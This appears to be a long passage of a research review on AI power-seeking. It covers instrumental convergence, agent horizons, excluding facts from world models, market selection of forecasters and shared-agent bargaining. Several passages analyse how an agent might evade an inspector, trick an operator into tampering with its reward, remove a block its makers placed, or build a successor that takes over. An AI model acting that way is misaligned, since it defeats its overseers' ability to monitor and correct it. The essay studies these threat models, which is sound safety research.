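Power may be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Turner and colleagues found a formal example in a small environment with random rewards, where the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the best choice only a third of the time.

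To find out what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and acting in ways that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and he distinguishes having more choices from having power in the ordinary sense. A prisoner with a large library, for example, has many choices but little power. The turbine example does account for what an agent loses by waiting, but only because the earnings per step and the delays are fixed in advance. It is an empirical question whether real agents face similar choices.

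Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. He proves that it is, under several definitions of power, for agents that care about final outcomes and don't discount the future. However, an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. A second dam and a local newspaper would each let the dam agent achieve things that the other wouldn't, so nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Absolute power is easier to rank, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can achieve anything the other options would allow. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to better predict the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that much power takes a long time to acquire, few agents with short horizons will have that chance.

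Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's choices by counting states. Suppose engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so according to the theorems most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, engineers have an easy way to get rid of dangerous ones. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's states are all much alike, then we can't infer much from the number of states about whether they would avoid shutdown either. The earlier table also assumes that the agent values different states differently. If it valued all 99 states equally, its chance of preferring them to shutdown would be 50 per cent at every discount factor.

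Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals show what any actual agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

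Turner has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In 2026 he argued that any prediction of dangerous behaviour needs a view of how an AI selects its plans. The world determines how much an agent lowers its chance of success by acting safely, but not whether the agent will accept the lower chance. Turner also separates the claim that most goals favour similar actions from the claim that most plans for achieving some very hard goal are dangerous. Anyone who talks about "most plans" has already assumed something about how likely an AI is to choose each one.

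A commenter replied that the range of possible plans might still be a good first explanation. Someone who closes a door between two containers of gas will almost never trap 55 per cent of the gas on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A fast enough machine could do it by moving the door at the right moments. The comparison works best if AIs choose almost blindly among the plans that would succeed. An agent with short foresight doesn't, because it can choose deliberately only among plans whose results it can follow. Its limits are part of what Turner says a prediction has to take into account.

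### Where long horizons come from

Short-sighted agents are likely to fail some of Carlsmith's conditions for a deliberate takeover attempt. Besides knowing enough about the world, an agent has to keep to its plan long enough to carry it out, and care about results far enough ahead for the attempt to succeed and the power to be of use. Carlsmith regards the argument that AI agents will meet this last condition as a weak point in the classic case for AI risk. Developers will want agents that can, for example, make money over the next year, which is a reason to expect agents that care about the next year but not about the whole future. A year could still be enough for an agent that could take over quickly.

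Petillo and colleagues suggest that training lengthens an agent's horizon through the "feedback gap", their term for the delay, uncertainty or depth of inference between an action and its feedback. The larger the gap, they think, the more an AI has to develop long-term planning, awareness of its situation and ways of influencing its surroundings. A language model learning to predict text faces almost no gap, because each guess at the next word gets a score immediately. In their view, this training produces simulators of human writing, whereas reinforcement learning, with its delayed rewards, produces agents.

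Petillo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that collects coins on a grid. If the coins are always in the same places, the agent can memorise a route. If the coins move, it has to learn to head for them, and if there are obstacles, it has to learn to get round them. If the reward also varies, it may learn strategies that help with almost any reward, such as seeking power. They offer this as an intuition and report no experiment. The intuition fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent needs a broad model because it must be able to achieve many different goals.

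If the hypothesis is right, trainers could discourage long-range planning by giving feedback at every step. The dam's owners might grade each hour's release as it happens instead of waiting for the year's revenue. But if the graders mark down a large release in May because it will leave the reservoir low in August, they are looking ahead on the agent's behalf, and the agent can learn to hoard water without predicting how much will be left in August.

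## Can an agent be made safe by keeping part of the world out of its model?

Besides shortening an agent's horizon, designers can limit its plans by restricting what its model covers, because an agent can deliberately aim only at outcomes that its model can express. A chess program doesn't threaten its opponent's family to make him resign, since it has no way to represent a family. *Agents are dangerous*, an explainer from Dovetail, a research group on the mathematical theory of agents, describes the world model as the only limit on what a general-purpose search can optimise. Designers might therefore hope to make a powerful agent safe by leaving out of its model whatever they don't want it to plan around, such as the people who oversee it.

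At best, keeping part of the world out of an agent's model prevents strategic harm. The agent can still cause harm as a side effect, as the dam agent does when it dries up the river, which its model has no variable for.

### Facts that return under another name

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers AIs that would not model some part of reality, or would model it only crudely. An AI with no detailed model of human minds, for example, would find it hard to manipulate its programmers. Excluding part of the world is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. In Yudkowsky's example, a simple attempt to build an AI that predicts everything very well except the contents of your basement would probably produce an AI with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job. Similarly, a good mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime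 would have to avoid adding up its digits, which shows that it is divisible by 9, and avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

Suppose the dam's designers remove the inspector from the agent's model but leave it a calendar and the dam's accounts. The inspector comes on the first Tuesday of each month, and floods on those days lead to fines. The agent will learn that large releases on first Tuesdays earn less, so it will make smaller ones on those days. It then evades the inspector without representing inspectors. But if the visits moved to Thursdays, this agent would pay fines until it learned the new pattern, whereas an agent that knew about inspectors might adjust as soon as it read the announcement.

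Researchers can look for such substitutes in language models by removing a subject from the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between a "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

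Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models to predict moves in chess games that never contained a check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual reply above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games. The models that had never seen a check were worse at recognising which replies were legal. One test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where only one move was legal in the first position and only the other was legal in the second. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the models trained on ordinary games.

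In a related experiment, the models could read replies to check but were not trained to predict them. One put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once Marosi and Antal restored the training, such models learned to reply to check with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model needs, or 3 to 8 per cent counting the steps needed to restart training. They also tested a made-up rule, created by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. New models learned the two rules equally fast, but models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the made-up rule as for the real one. Their knowledge of the rest of chess had prepared them specifically for the real rule.

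Keeping a subject out of the training data can still leave a real gap in a model's knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text word by word. Their largest models did no better than guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. With the best filter, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and this gap was wider for larger models.

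Marosi and Antal's results suggest how both findings can be true. As a model improves, its general knowledge makes up for less of what the missing examples would have taught, so the gap widens. The same improvement makes the skill easier to learn once the examples are restored. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder by training a model against medical knowledge throughout its main training. That model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one whose data had only been filtered.

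Yudkowsky accepts that an exclusion may be good enough without being perfect, and these experiments support that for a model that gets no further training. Exclusion is harder to maintain in an agent that keeps learning as it works, because the work may supply the missing examples, as it does for the dam agent each time it is fined.

### Actions that seem to stay inside the computer

An agent can know about people without planning to affect them if its model includes no way for its actions to affect them. Cohen and Hutter use this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to defend imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and then do it. Critics fear that a very good predictor would contain a subroutine for deciding what to think about next, and that this subroutine would seize control of the world to make the predictor more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply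 that the subroutine would need a model of what its choices do, and they compare two candidate models.

In Model N, the subroutine's choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction, and the model leaves out any effects after that computation ends. In Model M, the choices set the state of a computer on Earth, which might affect the rest of the planet through a hardware flaw. Both models describe people in detail, since the subroutine has to help predict them, but its choices can change what happens to those people only in Model M.

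Both models fit the subroutine's past experience, so the subroutine should favour the simpler one, which Cohen and Hutter argue is Model N. Model M, they say, needs an extra rule for changing one computer in the modelled Earth. One objection is that this rule is unnecessary because a good model of Earth already includes the computer. They answer that a planner has to work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and a description of Earth contains only the choices it does make.

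Suppose that rule takes 20 bits to describe. A common way of scoring simplicity halves a model's prior probability for each extra bit, so Model M starts out about a million times less likely than Model N. That ratio stays the same as long as the two models make the same predictions. But if the subroutine's choices had visible effects outside, and Model M gave each effect twice the probability that Model N did, 20 such observations would make the models equally likely. A single event could be enough if Model N gave it almost no probability. Cohen and Hutter consider such evidence unlikely, because engineers take great care that a running computation affects nothing except through its output. A subroutine that relies on Model N also has no reason to look for exceptions.

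The argument is fairly convincing for a predictor whose job ends with its prediction, but it doesn't extend to agents that act on the world and observe the results. The dam agent sees the reservoir fall whenever it opens a gate, so it would soon have to abandon a model in which its actions stay inside the computer. Model N also prevents harm only while it is true, as Mythos 5's mistake about the internet showed.

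### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to make something like Model N true by design. Their agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in questions and rewards the answers. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps. It cares only about reward in the current episode, so it has nothing to gain from changing the outside world, however much it knows about that world. It is less short-sighted than a purely myopic agent because it plans to the end of the episode.

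BoMAI still has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could get this wrong. It might conclude that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number the computer ends up storing, and both theories fit the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory. On the second theory, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters that memory.

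Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models for the memory they use to simulate events during an episode. Memory used between episodes isn't penalised, so a model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then update it before the next episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must simulate those events as they happen, which should take more memory. If each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's prior weight by β, ten extra units divide the weight by about a thousand at β = 0.5 and by ten billion at β = 0.1.

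"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only models that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that does give it such a reason needs more memory than the true model. The paper supports this assumption with an informal argument and some evidence that successful agents used more memory in larger test environments. The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's behaviour before then, when its model may still be wrong. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

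The sealed room also contains a human operator, and BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not the answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, since a bad answer is not an existential threat. But the operator eventually leaves the room and may act on what the agent said.

### Bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes limiting an AI's task rather than its knowledge. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a particular job with limited time and resources. LessWrong's entry contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows a lot about the world, but that knowledge doesn't give it any goal beyond translating. Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a narrow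 job discourages other activity, because time spent on anything else makes the system less efficient.

This approach is harder to apply to advice, because an adviser that aims at results has a reason to manipulate its clients. Drexler suggests scoring advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it. Suppose a new release schedule is worth 10 to the dam's owners, who would accept an honest account of it half the time and a misleading account nine times out of ten. An adviser scored on actual results expects 5 from the honest account and 9 from the misleading one. An adviser scored as if the owners had accepted expects 10 from either, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Drexler acknowledges that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

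### Do blind spots close as agents improve?

Any of these limits could weaken as an agent learns. *Agents are dangerous* points out that an agent with the right observations could begin to model itself, and could then choose to change its own design. If the dam agent's model came to include the program that makes its forecasts, the agent might work out that a program with a rainfall variable would earn more, and add one. Each improvement could then reveal others. But the first step requires a model that can represent programs, so a dam agent whose model can represent only water levels and prices could not take it, however much data it had.

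An agent might also deliberately remove a limit on its model. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose makers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case one of them influences it. The AI notices the block, suspects that a hostile superintelligence put it there, and removes the block to make sure it is still serving its real makers. The paper acknowledges that this is a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. But a more ordinary version seems plausible, because a blind spot in an otherwise good model produces forecasts that keep going wrong in the same way, and a capable agent has reason to find out why.

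Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, uses that name for the general thesis that AI systems become more consequentialist as they become more capable. If the thesis is true, designers can't rely on a system's blind spots to last. Krueger offers a counterexample from supervised learning, in which a system learns to label examples such as photographs. Some photographs are ambiguous, so skill alone can't bring perfect accuracy. A consequentialist that cared only about accuracy would prefer to change the test so that every photograph showed a cat. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners don't do this even when they could. A strong form of the thesis predicts that they would start to with enough capacity and pressure.

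Krueger suspects that the strong form is wrong. He thinks an agent might keep improving its reasoning without ever crossing certain boundaries, just as someone who counts upwards by ones never reaches infinity. But even a lasting limit may not make an agent safe. One commenter, Donald Hobson, imagines an agent that cares only about the next hour and builds a successor that cares only about its own first hour. Long after that hour has passed, the successor has taken over the universe and devotes its resources to time travel and to the possibility that its clock is wrong. Krueger replies that a completely myopic agent, which considers only its current decision, probably wouldn't build a successor.

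*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners would influence their future data to make it easier to predict. In one experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary learners almost never exploited this. When an outer loop trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, learners in large populations often gave up immediate accuracy to get easier data later.

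In the second experiment, an agent that values only its immediate reward repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step, so a myopic agent should always refuse. Simple learners did refuse, but they often cooperated when the outer loop was added. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated most of the time in three of five runs even without the outer loop. Because it tended to repeat its last choice, it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the second choice with the point earned by the first. The forest agent overrated hugs because of a similar error.

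None of these learners had to represent its influence on its own future data. The outer loop kept the ones that benefited from that influence. Leaving something out of an agent's model therefore doesn't prevent selection from favouring agents that exploit it. If the dam's owners try several versions of an agent each year and keep the one with the fewest fines, they may end up with one that evades the inspector, even if no version has a model of inspections.

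Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each inherited the results of another's choices. This largely worked in the two small experiments but not in a simulation of news recommendation, where the outer loop made the recommender more accurate but also made it change readers' interests faster.

Agents can also make up for a missing ability by using their surroundings. In the discussion of Krueger's essay, one commenter cites simulated OpenAI robots that had no internal memory. OpenAI believed that some of them stored information in the position of their arms. Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that even if a system never becomes an agent, somebody could use it to build one.

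### When somebody else carries out the plan

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that has no goals of its own, keeps no memory between answers and can do only about as much thinking as a person could in ten seconds. When the user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the same model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

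The user reads the program and decides not to run it. In one imagined alternative, the program crashes. In another, it places a dozen orders for paperclips. In a third, copies of the model write better programs, save their results in a database and gradually form a system that pursues paperclips without limit. In each case, the model proposes the program because a program like that might work, not because it has a hidden motive.

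The last outcome depends on a long series of programs working, and the story doesn't show that this is likely. But as the story illustrates, limits on a single answer don't necessarily limit a system that uses thousands of them. Saved results supply the memory that each answer lacks, so later answers can continue plans that earlier ones began. People now routinely build agents like this from language models, and the agents in AISI's tests are examples.

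Drexler's rule for advice wouldn't exclude the paperclip program. The rule removes any reason to talk the user into running the program, but it still gives the highest score to whatever would produce the most paperclips if run. Drexler accepts that avoiding harmful options depends on how well somebody assesses them. A system that only proposes plans is safer than one that acts, because people can refuse its plans, but that helps only if they can tell which ones to refuse.

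The user in the story can tell because the program is only a few lines long. Suppose instead that the dam's owners ask an adviser for the most profitable schedule for the next ten years, and it gives them 87,600 hourly gate settings. The adviser's model has no variable for the village, and the adviser can't open the gates itself. If the owners follow the schedule, they may flood the village as the dam agent would have, unless one of them thinks to compare the largest releases with the height of the riverbank.

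## When agents bet or bargain on different predictions, who ends up with the resources?

An agent that competes with others needs a better model than theirs, but that model can still be quite inaccurate. Economists have studied this most thoroughly in markets, where agents bet their wealth on forecasts and good forecasters win money from bad ones. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that this trading drives bad forecasters out, which economists call the market selection hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, it explains how some agents could outcompete the rest, which is the fourth step of the argument about dominance.

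### Betting on a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Agent A believes the probability is 0.55 and agent B believes it is 0.7. Each starts with 100 units of money. Before every toss, each stakes everything it has, split between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs. On the first toss, A puts 55 on heads and 45 on tails, while B puts 70 on heads and 30 on tails. After each toss, the agents divide the whole pot in proportion to what each staked on the winning side.

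If the coin lands heads, A gets 55/125 of the pot of 200, which is 88, and B gets 112. If it lands tails, A gets 120 and B gets 80. Each head multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.55/0.7, and each tail multiplies it by 0.45/0.3. After h heads and t tails,

W_A / W_B = (0.55^h × 0.45^t) / (0.7^h × 0.3^t).

The top line is the probability that A gave to that sequence of tosses, and the bottom line is the probability that B gave to it. Relative wealth therefore depends only on the probability each agent gave to the events that happened.

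Over many tosses, about 60 per cent land heads, and the winner is the agent whose belief q is closer to the true probability p in relative entropy:

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero for an exact belief and positive for any other. It is about 0.0051 nats per toss for A and 0.0226 for B, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The logarithm of the ratio of A's wealth to B's grows by the difference, about 0.0175 per toss on average.

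| Tosses | Typical ratio of A's wealth to B's | Chance that B is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 31% |
| 500 | 6,300 | 11% |
| 2,000 | over a million billion | 0.6% |

A ends up with almost everything, even though it is also wrong. A would lose to an agent that believed 0.6, but more slowly than B loses to A. That agent would typically need about 1,360 tosses to become a thousand times richer than A, while A needs about 395 to become that much richer than B.

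*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) derives the same rule for a market in which traders consume a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and bet the rest. It notes that wealth shares change exactly as a Bayesian statistician's confidence in each trader's theory would. The market price of a claim that pays 1 if the coin lands heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. With A and B, the price starts at 0.625, passes through the correct value of 0.6 when A holds two thirds of the money, and ends up near 0.55. The price is more accurate at the start, when the two agents' errors partly cancel, than at the end, when A, the better forecaster, holds nearly all the money.

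A prediction can be closer to the truth in percentage points but further from it in relative entropy. Suppose the true probability of a flood is 2 per cent. An agent that puts it at 0.01 per cent is only about 2 percentage points out, while one that puts it at 10 per cent is 8 points out. But the second agent wins in the long run, because the first loses nearly everything it has when a flood comes. An agent that gives floods no chance at all stakes nothing on them, so it gains on more careful rivals every year until the first flood, when it loses everything.

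### The general results

The result in the coin example depends on both agents staking money in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose instead that a bookmaker offers even money on the same coin. A very cautious agent that knows the true probability might bet 5 per cent of its wealth on heads each time, while an equally cautious one that overestimates the chance of heads bets 15 per cent. The second agent's wealth typically grows by about 1.9 per cent a toss and the first's by 0.9 per cent. After 500 tosses, the agent with the wrong belief is about 155 times richer, because its error has offset its excessive caution.

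Blume and Easley found in 1992 that, among traders who all save at the same rate, those who bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody bets this way, the most accurate trader may not win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that when traders choose how much to save and discount the future equally, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out the others, even if none of them maximises expected log wealth.

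Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Competitive markets produce such allocations if they are complete, which means that traders can bet on every possible event. Whether a trader survives then depends only on its beliefs and its discount factor β, which measures its patience. Its attitude to risk makes no difference. Where the same random process repeats each period, as with the coin, each trader has a survival index:

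s = ln β − D(p‖q).

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market sees its consumption shrink towards zero. Patience can make up for a worse forecast. If A has a discount factor of 0.95, B outlasts it with any discount factor above about 0.967, even though B's belief is further from the truth.

This market is about as competitive as plex's thesis about power-seeking requires, because any lasting difference in saving eventually determines who ends up with the wealth. If two traders have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the more patient one is about 200 times richer after 500 periods. It wins because it consumes less of its wealth, regardless of what it wants the money for.

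Blume and Easley find that among Bayesian traders whose models include the truth, the market favours those with fewer parameters to estimate, because they learn faster. Alver and Precup's squirrel gained a similar advantage by leaving the weather out of its model. A smaller model helps only if it still includes the truth. Otherwise, the trader whose model is closest to the truth wins.

A trader with wrong beliefs can survive if a rival's beliefs are worse. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2012) studies traders who watch a public signal about economic growth, and finds that one who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who greatly overestimates how informative it is. Muraviev also finds that attitudes to risk matter again when the economy grows, and that the less risk-averse of two otherwise identical traders survives. Blume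 and Easley's theorem assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds, and they warn that it may fail if resources grow too quickly.

Ties prevent anyone from winning for good. If B put the probability of heads at about 0.649, its beliefs would be exactly as far from the truth as A's in relative entropy. Neither trader would vanish, and each would sometimes hold nearly everything. *The Market Organism* proves that, with more than three possible outcomes, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of equally fit rivals vanishes, while the rivals with more extreme beliefs survive.

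### Markets in which bad forecasters survive

An accurate agent can take an inaccurate one's money only if they can bet on whatever they disagree about. Suppose a summer in the dam's valley can be dry, normal or wet enough to cause a flood, and the only bet on offer is whether the summer will be dry. The dam agent and the canal agent agree about the chance of a dry summer, but the dam agent wrongly thinks floods almost never happen. It never loses money in the market because of this mistake, since the bet pays the same in a flood summer as in a normal one.

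*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) compares the number of independent securities in a market with the number of possible states of the world. When the two are equal, only one set of beliefs can explain a trader's choices at the market's prices. With fewer securities, many sets of beliefs lead to the same trades, including some that are far from the truth, so a trader that survives with one of these sets would survive with any of them. Coury and Sciubba also construct markets in which a trader survives despite being less patient and less accurate than its rival, and in which that trader's false beliefs affect prices.

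When traders can't bet on every outcome, the worse forecaster can even end up with more of the resources. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much, which has the same effect as being more patient, and so comes to dominate the market.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes another way that mistaken investors can earn more than well-informed ones. In its model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. One always costs 1, while the other is in limited supply and its price depends on demand. Noise traders, who mistake meaningless signals for information, misjudge the second asset's future price by an amount that changes unpredictably. A well-informed investor who sees that this asset is cheap would like to buy a lot of it. But investors in the model live for only two periods, and noise traders may be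 even more pessimistic when the investor has to sell. The investor therefore buys cautiously, which leaves the asset cheap and its average return high. Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of it, so they can earn more than the well-informed investor, as a reward for bearing a risk that noise traders create.

A high average return doesn't guarantee lasting wealth. A gambler who bets everything on heads at even money earns an average return of 20 per cent a toss on the coin above, but loses everything at the first tail. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) therefore examines wealth itself. It finds that traders who misjudge how variable returns are can, with a probability close to one, eventually hold a high share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and consume more. These traders don't affect prices in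 the model, so the result doesn't show what would happen once they were rich enough to move the market.

The theorems also assume that people add up their satisfaction over time in a way that ties their dislike of risk to their willingness to postpone consumption. Economists often use recursive preferences instead, which allow the two to vary separately. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that under such preferences, when markets are complete and all traders are equally patient, traders with wrong beliefs can survive alongside traders with right ones, or come to dominate them.

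Traders with partial models can distort a market even if each has statistically correct beliefs about an asset's price next period. Eyster and Piccione (2012), in *An Approach to Asset-Pricing Under Incomplete and Diverse Perceptions*, model such traders, who use different incomplete theories. Limits on short-selling (betting that the price will fall) weaken the influence of those who think the price is too high. As the number of theories grows, the price rises, and it exceeds even the most optimistic trader's estimate of the value of the asset's future dividends.

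Accuracy may still be useful, but these exceptions make it unsafe to infer from an agent's wealth that it predicts well, or to assume that agents with bad models will lose their resources before they do much damage. It is also not always desirable to complete the market so that selection favours accurate agents. A and B both expect to profit from their bets, but the bets only move money between them. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way of judging welfare when beliefs differ, and by that standard restrictions such as borrowing limits can be an improvement.

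### Following the crowd

Selection can also act on how agents interpret evidence. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) models agents that receive signals about which of two states of the world holds. The more accurate an agent's belief about the state's probability, the more likely it is to survive. Standard agents know how reliable the signals are. Other agents choose between two "narratives", one that understates the signals' reliability and one that overstates it. Over-confident agents pick the narrative that best fits the signal given what they already believe, and under-confident agents pick the one that fits worst. Conformists pick the narrative that brings their belief closer to the population's average, and anti-conformists do the opposite.

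Suppose signals are right 70 per cent of the time, but a weaker narrative puts this at 60 per cent and a stronger one at 80. The average agent thinks the first state has a 60 per cent chance. A conformist who gives it 30 per cent receives a signal favouring that state. Its belief would rise to 39 per cent under the weaker narrative and 63 under the stronger, so it chooses the stronger, which brings it closer to the average. A conformist who already believed 60 per cent would choose the weaker narrative to stay closer to the average. Both conformists update in the direction of the signal, and the average belief affects only how far they move.

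In Innocenti and Rozzi's simulations, conformists make up the largest share of the population at every level of uncertainty tested. Standard agents do worse, even though they know how reliable the signals are, because all the agents treat the signals as evidence about one fixed fact when the state is drawn afresh each period. If the first state occurs 60 per cent of the time, a standard agent gradually becomes nearly certain of it. Following the average reduces the variance of a conformist's belief, but the belief inherits any bias in the average. That bias stays small because selection keeps removing the agents who would pull the average away from the truth.

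Under-confident agents do relatively well when the two states are about equally likely, and standard and over-confident agents do better when one state is much more likely. All five types persist, partly because the model replaces agents that leave with newcomers of random types. The conformists' success depends on the other agents, because an average is a useful guide only while it contains other people's judgement. Their success therefore doesn't show that a population of conformists would track the truth.

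### Sharing one agent

Instead of betting against each other, parties who disagree could build one agent to act for them all. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that if the parties have the same beliefs, this agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, because any other policy could be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that this rule no longer holds when the parties' beliefs differ.

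Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy before they see the cake, but a robot that keeps a fixed weight on each person's utility cannot carry it out.

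In general, a Pareto-optimal agent for two parties chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂].

The bargain sets the starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each party's model gave to everything the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. Each party's expected utility is based on its own beliefs. As observations come in, the agent therefore gives more priority to the goals of whichever party predicted them better.

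The coin calculation also applies to a shared agent that watches the tosses. If it starts with equal weights on A's and B's utilities, after 500 typical tosses it gives A's about 6,300 times the weight of B's. If A and B both value resources logarithmically, it divides the resources exactly as their bets would have. Smaller disagreements may not change the division. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure of the colour they predicted, their shared agent's weights after seeing the cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and it would still cut the cake in half. A bet on the colour appeals to them only if each is more than two thirds sure.

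*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simple agent of this kind, built to act for two parties and tested on a simulated frozen lake. One party believed every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed moves would fail a fifth of the time and wanted goal 2. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first party had given failure no chance, so its weight immediately fell to zero.

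The losing party's estimate of its future reward fell sharply in both cases. Desai and colleagues warn that such a party may be tempted to stop cooperating. For example, Alice and Bob both like the bargain before they see the cake, but once it turns out to be green, Alice would rather have half of it than keep to the bargain.

Critch lists other limitations. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one party may know things the other would want to learn before agreeing, and either may misreport its beliefs or goals to get a better deal. Pareto optimality also guarantees very little, since an agent that serves one party and completely ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. Each party's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without an agreement.

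The theorem also implies that people who worry about rare events can lose influence over an agent even when their predictions are more accurate. Suppose the dam's owners and the village share an agent that starts by giving their goals equal weight. The owners put the chance of a serious flood at 1 per cent a year, and the villagers put it at 10 per cent. After 20 years without a flood, the agent gives the owners' goals nearly seven times the weight of the villagers'. If a flood comes the next year, the villagers' goals get the larger weight, but only after their houses have flooded. The true chance might have been 6 per cent all along, which is closer in relative entropy to the villagers' estimate than to the owners'.

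Critch and Russell hope that agents of this kind will make sharing an AI system more attractive to countries that might otherwise race to build their own. This is plausible because each side expects its own forecasts to prove more accurate. But for the same reason, each side may agree to a policy that will eventually give nearly everything to whichever side forecasts better, even if that side has worse goals.

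### Wealth that changes hands without a bet

All of these results assume that agents keep what they win and lose only what they staked. An agent that is bad at predicting coin flips but good at predicting guards can steal the winnings, and one with an army can seize resources without forecasting anything its rivals bet on. The theorems on market selection don't cover how fast such an agent would gain resources. The shared agent needs protection too, because its priorities shift peacefully only if the losing party can't seize it or switch it off.

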